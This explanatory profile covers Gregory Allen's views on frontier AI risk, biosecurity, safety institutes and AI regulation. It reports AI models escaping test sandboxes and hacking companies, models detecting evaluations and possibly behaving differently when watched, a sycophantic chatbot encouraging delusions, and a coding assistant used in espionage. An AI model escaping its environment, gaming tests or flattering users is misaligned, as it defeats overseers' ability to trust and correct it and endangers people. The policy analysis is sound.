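# Gregory C. Allen's views on frontier AI risk and safety regulation

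## Who is Gregory Allen, and where has he set out his views on AI risk?

Gregory C. Allen is an American policy analyst who works on artificial intelligence, semiconductors and defense technology. He helped run AI strategy at the US Department of Defense, then became the founding director of the AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a bipartisan think tank in Washington. He now heads his own firm, Decision Tree Research. Most of his influence has come from his work on export controls, the government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Since 2017 he has also written and talked about the catastrophic risks of AI (harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to society) and what governments should do to reduce them, but he has never gathered those views in one place.

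### Career

Allen studied political science at Washington University in Saint Louis and then earned a joint degree in public policy and business at Harvard. He was formerly an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. CNAS's short profile *Gregory C. Allen* lists positions at the rocket company Blue Origin, Samsung, the robot maker iRobot, the consultancy Avascent and the White House science office.

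At the Pentagon, Allen was director of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Defense Department set up in 2018 to bring AI into military use. According to CSIS (2022), he oversaw the department's AI strategy, pushed through policy and personnel reforms so that the armed forces could adopt AI faster, developed mechanisms for AI governance and ethics, and met often with foreign governments and militaries, including China's. The job required him to pursue both speed and safeguards, and he has continued to speak of them together. When he joined CSIS in April 2022 to direct a new AI Governance Project, he spoke of "accelerating the responsible and beneficial adoption of AI".

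A year later the entrepreneur Romesh Wadhwani, a CSIS trustee, committed $5 million to a Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, with Allen in charge. CSIS (2023) tasked the center with helping officials understand new technologies and their effects on US national security. In the announcement, Allen listed "robust protections" alongside technology adoption and "agile governance". This press-release language commits him to little, and he did not specify what the protections were against. The announcement does show that he worked at a national security institution whose main readers were government officials.

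Aalok Mehta became the center's director in November 2025. According to CSIS (2025), he had worked on AI policy at Google and OpenAI. Allen stayed on as a senior adviser and continued to host the center's podcast. In the April 16, 2026 episode, CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*, Allen announced that he was leaving and introduced Mehta as the new host. SEMICON Taiwan's *Mr. Gregory Allen*, a speaker biography for the chip industry trade fair that September, describes Decision Tree Research as an independent firm focused on the geopolitics of strategic technologies. Allen also writes a newsletter, *Decision Tree*.

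### The terms of the debate

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that counted as frontier in 2023 is ordinary now, so a proposal from that year about "frontier models" covers different systems today.

People who worry about such models usually separate two dangers. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. On a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a speaker gives what he calls a classic example, in which a system good enough to help with scientific research might also make biological weapons cheaper and put them within reach of many more people. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it, which can happen without any malicious person being involved. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a sandbox (a sealed-off test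 environment) and hacked the AI company Hugging Face on its own, a small-scale case that points toward loss of control. Allen discussed it that summer on *The AI Power Podcast*, the weekly show he started after leaving CSIS.

The distinction matters for policy because the remedies differ. Screening users can reduce misuse, but it doesn't help when a model escapes from its developer's test.

Allen discusses AI safety institutes and executive orders throughout his work. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models. Britain and the United States both announced one in November 2023, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its standing within government is unsettled. In July 2026 International Business Times' *Another AI Leader In The Trump Admin Has Quit* (2026) reported that the head of the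 administration's AI safety and security organization had left after three months. An executive order is a directive from the president to federal agencies. It is fast because it needs no vote in Congress, but a later president can revoke it, and it can place duties on private companies only where an existing law gives the government that power.

### The 2017 study

Allen's first long statement on AI risk was *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 132-page study he wrote with Taniel Chan for the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community. Harvard's Belfer Center published it in July 2017.

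Allen and Chan argue from history. They compare AI with four technologies that had already changed warfare: nuclear weapons, aircraft and spacecraft, cyber weapons, and biotechnology. They ask how destructive each technology is, how expensive and hard it is to build, how far its civilian and military uses overlap, and how easily a rival can see what is being done with it. They then look at how well the US government managed the four earlier technologies.

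Their main finding is that AI could transform national security as much as nuclear weapons did, though it differs from them in most other ways. A nuclear program needs rare materials and large plants, which few countries can afford and which satellites can find. AI is largely software. Private companies lead its development, civilian and military versions share the same techniques, and outsiders have trouble telling what a laboratory has built. A government that wants to restrain AI therefore can't rely on several of the features that made nuclear weapons possible to control.

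The study examines the effects on military, informational and economic power. Some of its examples have proved fairly accurate. Allen and Chan expected that cheap commercial drones would give weak states and armed groups a kind of long-range precision strike, that software would take over much of the skilled work in advanced hacking, and that forged audio and video would become cheap and convincing enough to damage trust in institutions.

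Allen and Chan draw lessons from the four histories, and the one about aircraft is the most pessimistic. In 1899 the powers meeting at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons and similar craft, but by the First World War they were bombing each other from the air. Allen and Chan conclude that military AI will be about as hard to resist as military aircraft were, so an outright ban is unrealistic and governments should aim to manage the competition safely. The history of biological weapons is more hopeful. The United States gave up its offensive program in 1969, and in their view it had a selfish reason to do so, because as such weapons became cheaper and simpler, they stood to benefit America's weaker enemies more than America. Restraint is therefore possible when a great power decides that a technology no longer favors it.

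Allen and Chan also draw on an example from trade. In the 1940s Britain sold Rolls-Royce Nene jet engines to the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers copied them, and the copies powered the MiG-15 fighters that British and American pilots faced over Korea. Allen and Chan argue from this that a government has to promote its technology industry and also sometimes restrain it. Allen returns to this idea in his later work on chips.

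They set three goals for policy: preserve US technological leadership, support peaceful uses of AI, and mitigate catastrophic risk. Under the last of these they recommend that

- the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the State Department study which uses of AI the United States should try to restrict by treaty;
- the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies set up organizations dedicated to AI safety;
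- DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, pay for work on fail-safe technology and on the trade-off between safety and performance;
- the government's standards institute and the National Security Agency look for ways to counter AI-made forgeries.

The proposal for safety organizations draws on the historical cases more directly than the other proposals do. Allen and Chan found that in all four fields, safety improved once the government created a formal body responsible for it and gave that body money, talented staff and enough authority to win bureaucratic fights. Good intentions spread across many offices achieved less. This is an argument for something like an AI safety institute, six years before one existed, although the bodies they had in mind would have been part of the defense and intelligence agencies.

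The study discusses misuse a fair amount but gives much less attention to loss of control, another risk people now associate with frontier AI. Allen and Chan treat safety mainly as a problem of engineering and management within government, where an agency under competitive pressure may field a system that usually performs well but fails badly when it does fail. None of their recommendations would require a private company to test a model before releasing it. This is hardly surprising, since no company sold a general-purpose model of the present kind in 2017, but it means that readers cannot infer Allen's position on today's safety laws from the study.

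The method is also weak because it relies on only four cases, all technologies with an obvious military use. A reader who thought AI was more like electricity or the computer would draw different lessons from other histories. The goals can also conflict, since a country racing to keep its lead may cut corners on safety. Allen and Chan's answer, that arms races can be managed, is as much a hope as a finding. Still, the study shows that well before ChatGPT made the subject fashionable, Allen saw reducing catastrophic risk as one of the main purposes of AI policy, alongside American leadership but not above it.

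### Where his later views appear

After 2017 the evidence is more fragmentary, and it varies in quality.

The papers Allen signed are the most reliable evidence of his views, since he chose the words and had time to revise them. Bylines still need checking. CSIS published its account of the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety in parts, and Michael Frank wrote part one, so the judgments in that part are not Allen's. The larger difficulty is that Allen's most careful writing is mostly about subjects other than AI safety. SEMICON Taiwan singles out two of his papers, and judging by their titles, both are about technology controls: *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from 2022, and, two years later, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*.

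Testimony is nearly as good a source, because a witness prepares a statement for the record and then has to answer questions he did not choose. Allen has testified several times before Congress, on AI and on the semiconductor supply chain. In 2023 he was a witness for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. It was his first appearance before the commission, according to its biographical note, USCC's *Gregory C. Allen*. However, the committee sets the topic, so if Allen doesn't mention loss of control at a hearing on chips, that is little evidence of what he thinks about it.

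Podcasts are by far the largest body of material. CSIS has published transcripts of some episodes that mark who is speaking, and the most useful are those in which Allen answers the questions. In January 2025 his colleague Andrew Schwartz interviewed him on two consecutive days, about new export rules in CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) and about a presidential directive in CSIS's *Executive Order on AI and Energy Infrastructure* (2025). The views in these transcripts are plainly his own, but he gave them quickly. The Biden administration released the export rules on January 13, and CSIS published the conversation about them the same day, so the transcript records Allen's first reaction to a long legal text rather than his settled view.

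Allen's interviews with guests reveal less about his own views, because he mostly asks the questions. He hosted a wide range of guests on *The AI Policy Podcast*, a fortnightly CSIS show. On February 10, 2026, he interviewed Stephen Clare and Stephen Casper, two writers of the second International AI Safety Report. Three weeks later, he interviewed Jai Ramaswamy and Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has opposed several proposals to regulate AI. A good host states each guest's case fairly and then challenges it, so Allen does not endorse the argument for a safety law, or the argument that the law would crush small companies, just by restating it. Only statements in which he speaks for himself, such as "I think" followed by a claim, are evidence of his views.

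For many episodes, the only easily searchable record is a one-paragraph description, which establishes only the topic. The description of *Predicting AI Policy in the Second Trump Administration*, from late 2024, lists almost four minutes on safety, from 7:37 to 11:27, before Allen and his co-host turn to export controls. It doesn't include what Allen wanted the new administration to do, and he may not have said, since the episode was a forecast. The descriptions of the summer 2026 episodes about models that broke out of their tests, from the new show he hosts with Adam Goodwin, also establish only the topic.

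CSIS's *The AI Policy Podcast* kept its name when Allen left. Mehta first appeared as the new host on May 28, 2026, and an episode from June 11 covers President Trump's June 2 executive order on AI innovation and security. Anyone searching for Allen's opinion of that order can easily land on an episode made after he left.

Finally, press quotations are short, and a journalist has selected them. CNAS (2017) reproduces part of a *Wired* article about the Harvard study, including Allen's remark that militaries everywhere had "essentially come to the same conclusion" about AI. The extract leaves out the previous sentence in *Wired*, which gives the conclusion that some technologies are so powerful that nobody can resist them. In context, the remark repeats the lesson of the 1899 ban as a prediction about how armies behave, but a reader of the extract could think Allen was recommending that behavior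 rather than describing it.

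## Which dangers from frontier AI does he treat as serious?

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, and Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories among researchers and executives, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. In June, Allen appeared on *AI Warnings Changed Everything*, an episode of another CSIS podcast, The Truth of the Matter. According to its description, he discussed how the debate had changed since the statement, but the description does not indicate whether he agreed that AI could cause human extinction.

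He has been much clearer about narrower dangers. He made his case on biological weapons in a long paper. The best evidence of his views on cyberattacks and loss of control is a 94-minute podcast from February 2026, in which he interviewed two writers of the International AI Safety Report and also spoke at length himself.

### Biological weapons

Allen's most detailed statement on a catastrophic risk is *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, which he wrote with Georgia Adamson and CSIS published on August 6, 2025. BABL AI's 2025 headline sums up the message: *AI Report Warns Falling Barriers Could Put Bioterrorism Within Reach*.

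Adamson and Allen regard the high cost of weapons of mass destruction as one of the greatest gifts to American security. Saddam Hussein's Iraq spent around $10 billion on a nuclear program and failed. But biological weapons have been getting cheaper to develop for decades. During the Second World War, the American program employed around 4,500 people and the Japanese one roughly 3,000. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make weapons from botulinum and anthrax with fewer than two dozen technical members and a budget in the millions of dollars. In 2017, two Canadian scientists rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, for $100,000, using custom DNA fragments that a commercial laboratory mailed to them. Adamson and Allen expect AI to reduce the number of experts needed still further. They worry about "evil morons" with a genius-level AI to help them, as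 well as the evil genius of Hollywood films.

They see two ways this could happen. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could guide a novice through an attack with a known pathogen. Biological design tools, which learn from genetic or protein data, could help someone create a worse pathogen than any in nature. Their example is a bird flu that keeps its reported death rate of more than 50 percent but spreads easily between people.

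They think the first danger is close, and most of their evidence comes from the AI companies. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and in April it said it expected to cross its own high-risk threshold soon. Less than a week later, researchers from SecureBio, MIT and other institutions found that OpenAI's o3 model had beaten 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols. In an Anthropic trial of bioweapons planning, one employee using Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91 percent, but the average participant scored below 80 percent, the level at which the company had decided a model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

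Allen also devoted a June 4, 2025 podcast episode to the safety tests of a later model, Claude Opus 4. In the August paper, he and Adamson wrote that outside testers had found the model's answers on some bioweapons topics more accurate and complete, and that Anthropic had activated its next level of security controls.

The second, more distant danger is that design tools could create a pandemic pathogen from scratch. Adamson and Allen accept that the tools cannot do this yet. They quote an unnamed biosecurity expert who expected substantial improvement in three to five years, but they themselves say only that such abilities "may be closer than they seem".

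Other experts had studied much the same field and were less worried. In December 2024 a group from universities, AI companies and research organizations found no known case of a biological AI tool causing real-world harm, and no support in the published literature for the idea that public language models significantly raised the risk. In March 2025 the US National Academies said existing data on viruses were probably too limited to train a model that could design one.

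Adamson and Allen reply that no serious security policy can attend only to "risks identical to those that have already occurred", as Pearl Harbor and September 11 showed. Their second, better reply is that the December group had relied on company tests from January and June 2024, and both companies had since raised their estimates of the danger. The group had also said that its findings did not extend to future models.

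Still, the CSIS paper slightly overstates the evidence. Adamson and Allen describe the companies' new assessments as warnings of "immediate" risk, but the OpenAI assessment they cite puts the threshold in the near future. The tests also measure knowledge and planning, and none shows that a novice could grow a pathogen, keep it alive and spread it. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed even though the group had money and members with advanced degrees.

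Adamson and Allen make a stronger case that existing defenses are weak. The developers of Evo, a biological design tool, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. They then published the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone can copy and use to run it. Within weeks, other scientists had trained the model further on a harmless family of viruses that infect humans. Epoch AI, a research institute, surveyed 370 biological models and found safeguards in fewer than 3 percent.

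Companies that make DNA to order are another line of defense, since they can refuse suspicious requests. But their screening relies heavily on lists, and the main federal list has only 63 agents and toxins. In a December 2024 study, researchers used AI to redesign harmful proteins, aiming to change their sequences but keep their function. For some proteins, every variant got past at least one of the screening programs companies use. After the researchers adjusted the software, detection rose to as much as 97 percent. The study supports Allen's case for better screening and suggests that defenders can catch up quickly once someone looks for the gap.

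Vice President JD Vance and others suspect that large technology companies welcome AI regulation because it hurts smaller rivals. Adamson and Allen don't dispute this in general, but they find the calls for greater security around bioweapons "grounded in good sense". They point out that even Mark Zuckerberg, who usually opposes AI regulation, thinks this risk deserves special attention.

Six months later, in The AI Policy Podcast's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), Allen was still thinking about the unskilled attacker. He distinguished between the best performance a thousand geniuses could get out of a model and what the model can do for an average user, and said he was "potentially more interested in the second one". He also recalled that while he and his colleagues were writing the biosecurity paper, some AI companies changed their policies and the models stopped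 answering their research questions. He told this as a funny story, but it also shows that safeguards can hinder people working on prevention.

### Cyberattacks

Allen thinks AI-enabled hacking is already happening. In the same episode of The AI Policy Podcast, he said he had been predicting AI's importance to cybersecurity for "more than 10 years". The 2017 study contains one such prediction. He felt that 2025 was the year the community "started seeing really substantive evidence" for its forecasts.

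He was referring to a case that Anthropic disclosed on November 13, 2025. Chinese state hackers had used Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, in an espionage campaign discovered in mid-September, according to RANE's *The Role of AI in State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage Campaigns* (2025). Allen stressed that AI agents had done "a huge share of the tasks" with little human oversight.

Some security specialists were less impressed. In Three Buddy Problem's *Anthropic Claude Code automating APT hacks, KnownSec leak*, the hosts saw self-promotion in Anthropic's claim to have found the first cyberattack run by AI. In Risky Business' *AI-Powered espionage will favor China* (2025), the analyst Tom Uren thought the campaign felt like a research project. But he expected the method to be very useful to attackers who don't need to reach a particular target, such as ransomware gangs, North Korean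 hackers and Chinese intellectual property thieves.

Allen knew about the doubts, because his November 21 episode for CSIS, *Trump's Draft AI Preemption Order, EU AI Act Delays*, covered the mixed reactions. The episode's description does not include his verdict, but by February he was citing the campaign without reservation. A company's wish for publicity is a reason to check its account, but it does not show that the campaign never happened. Uren's reading fits Allen's broader view fairly well.

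Allen was more careful about how much harm AI is doing in this field. His guest Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, compared the known case to a cockroach, because where you see one, there may be a hundred more. Allen developed the idea, reasoning that defenders catch only some attacks and companies disclose only some of those, so AI-enabled cybercrime could already be "rampant" while the public is only dimly aware of it. His other guest, Stephen Clare, pointed out that there was little evidence of a significant rise in the number or severity of cyberattacks overall. Allen accepted that the net effect would be hard to work out, since AI also helps defenders.

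He had already discussed scepticism about such dangers on June 27, 2025, in an episode with Miles Brundage and Chris Rohlf on protecting model weights from theft. The episode also covered the charge of "AI security doomerism", the complaint that warnings about AI and security are exaggerated. It shows that he thought the charge was worth discussing, but not how he would answer it.

Publicly available weights make it harder to stop misuse by hackers or would-be bioterrorists. In the February episode of The AI Policy Podcast, Casper reported that testers at Britain's AI Security Institute had once needed minutes to get past the safeguards on leading models and now needed more like 12 hours. He then described roughly 8,000 freely downloadable models that people had altered to remove such safeguards. Allen said that if attackers can make an "end run" around the protected models, the barriers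 may not be rising "in a meaningful way". Attackers who switch may have to accept a weaker model, though, because the model that is easiest to strip of its safeguards may not be the most capable one.

### Loss of control

Allen has said less about loss of control than about misuse, and he has approached it mainly as a problem of testing. Clare raised it in the February conversation by describing the extreme case, in which people might never regain control. Allen said the past year had added "some really interesting data points" and asked Clare to describe them. He did not dismiss the idea or say how likely he thought it was.

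The main one was that AI models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. This worried Allen because training can give a model something like a goal, such as pleasing the user or getting the answer right. If the model can also tell an evaluation from real use, it may behave well enough in the evaluation to win approval and behave differently afterwards. Clare was more cautious, noting that researchers don't understand what drives these cases, so they need not assume that the model has a strategy.

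Allen then offered an analogy that doesn't depend on any such assumption, though he called it highly problematic. Carmakes use a crash-test dummy of a certain height, weight and build. A car that protects the dummy will protect people of similar build but may do much worse for someone far taller or shorter. AI developers have put great effort into testing models before release. Allen asked "how would we know" if those tests stopped predicting how models behave in the real world.

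The crash-test analogy covers only one of two problems with testing. If a dummy represents some passengers badly, engineers can fix that sampling error by using more dummies. But a model that detects a test may behave differently during it, like a car that performs differently in the crash laboratory, and more tests of the same kind would not expose this. Allen was aware of this second problem, since his earlier explanation covers it.

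Casper added that the worst behavior testers find is only a lower limit on how badly a model can behave. When Allen pressed him for an example, Casper chose the version of ChatGPT that in 2025 flattered users to the point of encouraging delusions and suicide. Allen asked whether such a failure was an extreme outlier or close to typical, in which case people should expect many more like it and "some stuff that's way worse".

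Allen was also interested in how companies organize safety. At Blue Origin, his former employer, certification under an aerospace safety standard had covered management as well as engineering. He asked who wins if the chief executive wants to launch and the chief safety officer says it isn't safe. Casper answered that many failures of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, now come more from poor management than from missing techniques. Allen found this a striking change from the years when people in the AI debate treated neural networks as black boxes that nobody could make safe.

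The point is hopeful but limited for this danger. Casper's examples were the flattering ChatGPT and several scandals involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Users could see those failures, and developers knew how to correct them. If a model behaved well only when observed, its developer wouldn't see a failure to correct.

By the summer of 2026, the discussion had moved beyond tests of what a model might do to an actual attack. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's model gained access to internal datasets and credentials when it escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The experts in the article considered the incident far from the worst that safety researchers fear. OpenAI had removed or reduced the model's guardrails for the test, so the case is better evidence of what such a model can do than of how it would behave with its normal safeguards.

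The reading list for CSIS's *Three More AI Hacking Incidents, and a Push to 'Pace the Frontier'*, an episode made after Allen had left, includes Anthropic's investigation of three further real-world incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Allen and Adam Goodwin returned to the subject on *The AI Power Podcast* after three leading companies disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and hacked real businesses. He gave these events two episodes within weeks, which suggests he thinks they matter but doesn't show how much they changed his estimate of the larger danger.

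### Timelines and the demand for proof

All these judgments depend partly on how fast AI improves. In January 2025 Allen covered forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, in an episode of his podcast. A year later he came closer to giving a view of his own. The second International AI Safety Report, by Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), includes four scenarios for progress up to 2030, and Allen went through them with his guests. Each has a historical parallel:

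| Scenario | Parallel |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Antibiotics, where discoveries became rarer after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | DNA sequencing, which improved at an increasing rate from 2000 to 2020 |

Allen remarked that people in Washington usually describe computer chips as the fastest-improving technology ever, although DNA sequencing improved faster. He insisted that serious people believed in each of the four scenarios. He said, "I have my theory of which of those scenarios is more likely", but did not reveal it. That is unusually reserved for someone whose job was to advise policymakers, and nobody can fairly quote him as expecting AGI by a particular year.

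Allen's case for acting early does not depend on predicting when the dangers will arrive. Clare had described what the report calls the evidence dilemma: AI's abilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects arrives slowly, so governments must either act on poor information or leave people exposed while they wait. This reminded Allen of Condoleezza Rice's warning, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, that the smoking gun might be a mushroom cloud. He acknowledged that she had been wrong about Iraq, where the intelligence was mistaken, but he still thought "the fundamental concern is right", because by the time governments are certain, it may be too late to do anything useful.

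This is a more general form of the biosecurity paper's argument, and Allen's example exposes its weakness. The same reasoning can justify a very costly response to a threat that does not exist, and it provides no way to tell such a threat from a real one. Clare passed on an objection from his co-lead, Carina Prunkl, who denies that it is a true dilemma because governments can also work to produce better evidence. Allen largely agreed, saying that there are still plenty of helpful things to do under uncertainty. Most of the measures he and Adamson propose against bioterrorism are of this kind. Testing models and screening DNA orders cost little compared with a pandemic, and the tests would produce some of the missing evidence. To justify anything much more expensive, such as halting the development of a model, Allen would need to estimate how likely the harm is, and he has not done so.

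## What has he said about the Bletchley summit, executive orders and safety laws?

Since 2023, governments have mostly asked companies to test their systems, report on them or publish safety plans, and have adopted few measures as drastic as halting a model. Allen has generally supported these milder steps. He made his fullest case in 2024, when he argued for government safety institutes. His views on later state laws are much harder to establish.

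### Biden's order and the Bletchley summit

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Much of the 63-page order directed federal agencies to produce studies and guidance. Its main demand on industry was that any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations tell the government about its development plans, security measures and safety test results. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national security. Henshall (2023) reported in *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* that no model had yet reached the threshold. By one estimate, GPT-4, then the most capable public model, was trained with about a fifth as much computing power.

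In July 2024, Allen interviewed Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, at an event that CSIS transcribed as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). He told her that the executive order "doesn't do a ton to actually regulate the development of AI", because most of it, apart from the reporting duty, led to voluntary guidelines. He called the computing threshold an imperfect measure that worked for now, and he expected the next generation of models to be ten times larger than the current one. He also thought the reports would help the institute's researchers by showing them the state of the art, and so what their guidance should cover.

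Kelly was less attached to the threshold. Smaller models were beating larger ones on some science tests, so her institute planned to watch for new capabilities in models of any size. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, one of Henshall's experts, pointed out that companies might train models just below the threshold to avoid reporting. Another, Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said it was "totally unclear" what would happen if a company reported that its model had failed a safety test. Allen asked Kelly whether companies would have to report safety problems as they arose, and she replied that the Commerce Department had not finished writing the rules.

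Within days of the order, CSIS published *The Biden Administration’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, but James Lewis, Emily Benson and Michael Frank wrote it, not Allen. Frank also wrote CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* and the first part, so neither gives Allen's opinion of the Bletchley summit.

At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in England on November 1 and 2, 2023, leaders from 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called it a landmark agreement. Six months later, Allen and Georgia Adamson assessed the summit in CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. They considered it a "global first" that had made safety a top concern for senior policymakers, who had previously talked more about AI ethics. They saw more tangible results in the new British and American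 safety institutes and in a panel of experts whose work became the International AI Safety Report. Their ranking was sensible, because the declaration was a non-binding statement of intent.

### The case for safety institutes

Allen attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. South Korea added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, and critics complained that this diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive. He and Adamson partly agreed. They also conceded that attendance and press coverage had fallen, as one would expect of an event billed as a "mini summit". But they judged Seoul a success because Japan, South Korea and Canada were now planning their own institutes, and ten countries and the European Union had agreed to link such institutes in a network.

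He was enthusiastic about institutes partly because he worried about the government's competence. He told Kelly that when the leading AI companies promised the White House in 2023 that they would allow outside testing, he had wondered who in the US government was qualified to do it. Now the institute had people like Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback. Allen and Taniel Chan had concluded in 2017 that a safety body needs money, talent and authority, and the new institute had the talent but no power to regulate.

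Allen did not seem to mind that the institute's newly drafted guidance on preventing the misuse of advanced models had no legal force. He explained that it might work anyway, because a bank's chief technology officer could read it and then ask Google or Microsoft to show that they were following it before the bank put their models in front of customers. He also thought safety would help AI spread, and said that far fewer people would buy an electric car if it had a 10 percent chance of bursting into flames.

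He and Adamson made the same argument with another car analogy in CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (October 2024). Brakes slow a car down, but nobody would dare to drive fast without them. They argued that the ability to test and correct AI systems should likewise speed up adoption.

Both comparisons work best when the person who buys a product also bears its risks. A driver wants good brakes, and a bank wants a chatbot that doesn't insult its customers. The victims of a biological attack planned with a chatbot would mostly be strangers to the company and its customer, so the market gives the company a weaker reason to protect them. Allen raised part of this problem when he asked Kelly why government should get involved if industry already had an incentive to be safe. She answered that the stakes were high and that federal agencies had national security expertise that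 companies lacked. The October paper adds that the institutes don't have the financial self-interest that makes people doubt the companies' safety work.

Adamson and Allen's model for such a body was the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars and rates them out of five stars. Most manufacturers in the United States volunteer for the ratings and use them in advertising. An AI company might likewise advertise that its model had passed the institute's tests. The example is a good one, but it also supports giving the institute powers that Adamson and Allen did not propose. The highway agency sets binding safety standards and can order recalls, and the AI institute could do neither.

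Internationally, Allen wanted countries to measure AI safety in the same way. He would have accepted, for example, Europe demanding a safety score of ten while the United States, with more appetite for risk, settled for a five. But he worried that the two might measure the score differently, which would force every American company to build separate compliance departments for separate markets. The October paper cites the European Union's AI Act as a pressing case. The Act covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, and EU officials had until May 2025 to draw up codes of practice for the models' developers, nearly all of them American. The network would let the United States work alongside those officials while they decided what the rules meant.

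He did not want the network to become a large bureaucracy. People often propose an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but Allen told Kelly he didn't think that model was a great fit. He gave no reason. One possible reason, given in the 2017 study, is that inspectors can look for nuclear plants and materials far more easily than for software. He and Adamson also warned that the same few government experts were already attending AI meetings at the G7, the United Nations and the OECD, so the network needed clear goals and deadlines.

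In October 2024, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies asked Congress to write the American institute into law by the end of the year. Congress did not, and the institute's future depended on the next president.

Biden's last large statement on AI safety and security was a national security memorandum dated October 24, 2024. It made the institute the main contact for companies that volunteered their models for government testing, and it pushed defense and intelligence agencies to use AI more. Allen discussed the memorandum's aims, its intended audience and the coming election in *The National Security Memorandum on AI*, an episode of The Truth of the Matter. The episode's description does not include his opinion of the memorandum. By January he was describing its demand for a plan to power AI data centers as the origin of Biden's next order.

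### After the change of president

Biden signed that order on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. It required the Defense and Energy Departments to each choose at least three sites on federal land where companies could build huge data centers powered by new clean energy. In an interview with CSIS that day, Allen welcomed the attempt to remove permitting delays. He predicted that the order would survive under Trump in a revised form, with less emphasis on clean energy. Trump instead revoked it in July 2025, but the order that replaced it largely matched the policy Allen had predicted, keeping the idea of building on federal land and dropping the clean energy condition.

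Trump revoked the main 2023 order on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting duty. Three days later he told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order, including the October memorandum. If Allen's description of the order was right, the repeal freed AI developers from very little regulation. But the government lost its only guaranteed source of information about new frontier models.

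His clearest comment on the new direction came during the Paris summit that February. He and Adamson had expected safety to have a smaller role there, because French officials had told CSIS it would be one of five topics. Vice President Vance went further, opening his speech by saying he had not come to talk about AI safety. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the final declaration. Allen told NPR (Shivaram, 2025, *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*) that there was "some reason to be concerned about the risk of overregulation", but warned that "completely throwing out the baby with the bathwater" on safety and security could give China an opening to lead.

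He chose an argument that might persuade an administration preoccupied with China, and it doesn't depend on how likely a catastrophe is. It also continues the case he made the year before, when he asked Kelly whether the United States wanted to lead on safety or react to others.

Allen devoted a 2025 episode of his CSIS podcast, *Unpacking the AI Action Summit*, to the Paris summit. The episode covered, among other topics, Britain's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June. Allen's detailed arguments for the institute predate that change, but they would still apply to a body that tests models under another name, provided it kept its experts and its access to the companies.

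Allen also covered the AI Impact Summit in India. In December 2025 he interviewed S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's technology ministry, about plans for the summit, and in February 2026 he recorded an episode in New Delhi on its last day. The episode's description covers India's goals, the investments announced and the speeches, and does not mention safety.

### State laws and the push to override them

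Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, and the states moved first. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and 80,000 Hours interviewed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who helped shape the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) discussed the veto on a podcast that October. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which Equity's *California just drew the blueprint for AI safety regulation with SB 53* presents as the first state law to require safety transparency from the biggest AI companies. The New Republic reports that New York has followed California's example. Its law is the RAISE Act, whose terms The Paypers set out in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

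| Bill | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Safety assessments, outside audits and liability for developers of advanced models | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours; applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

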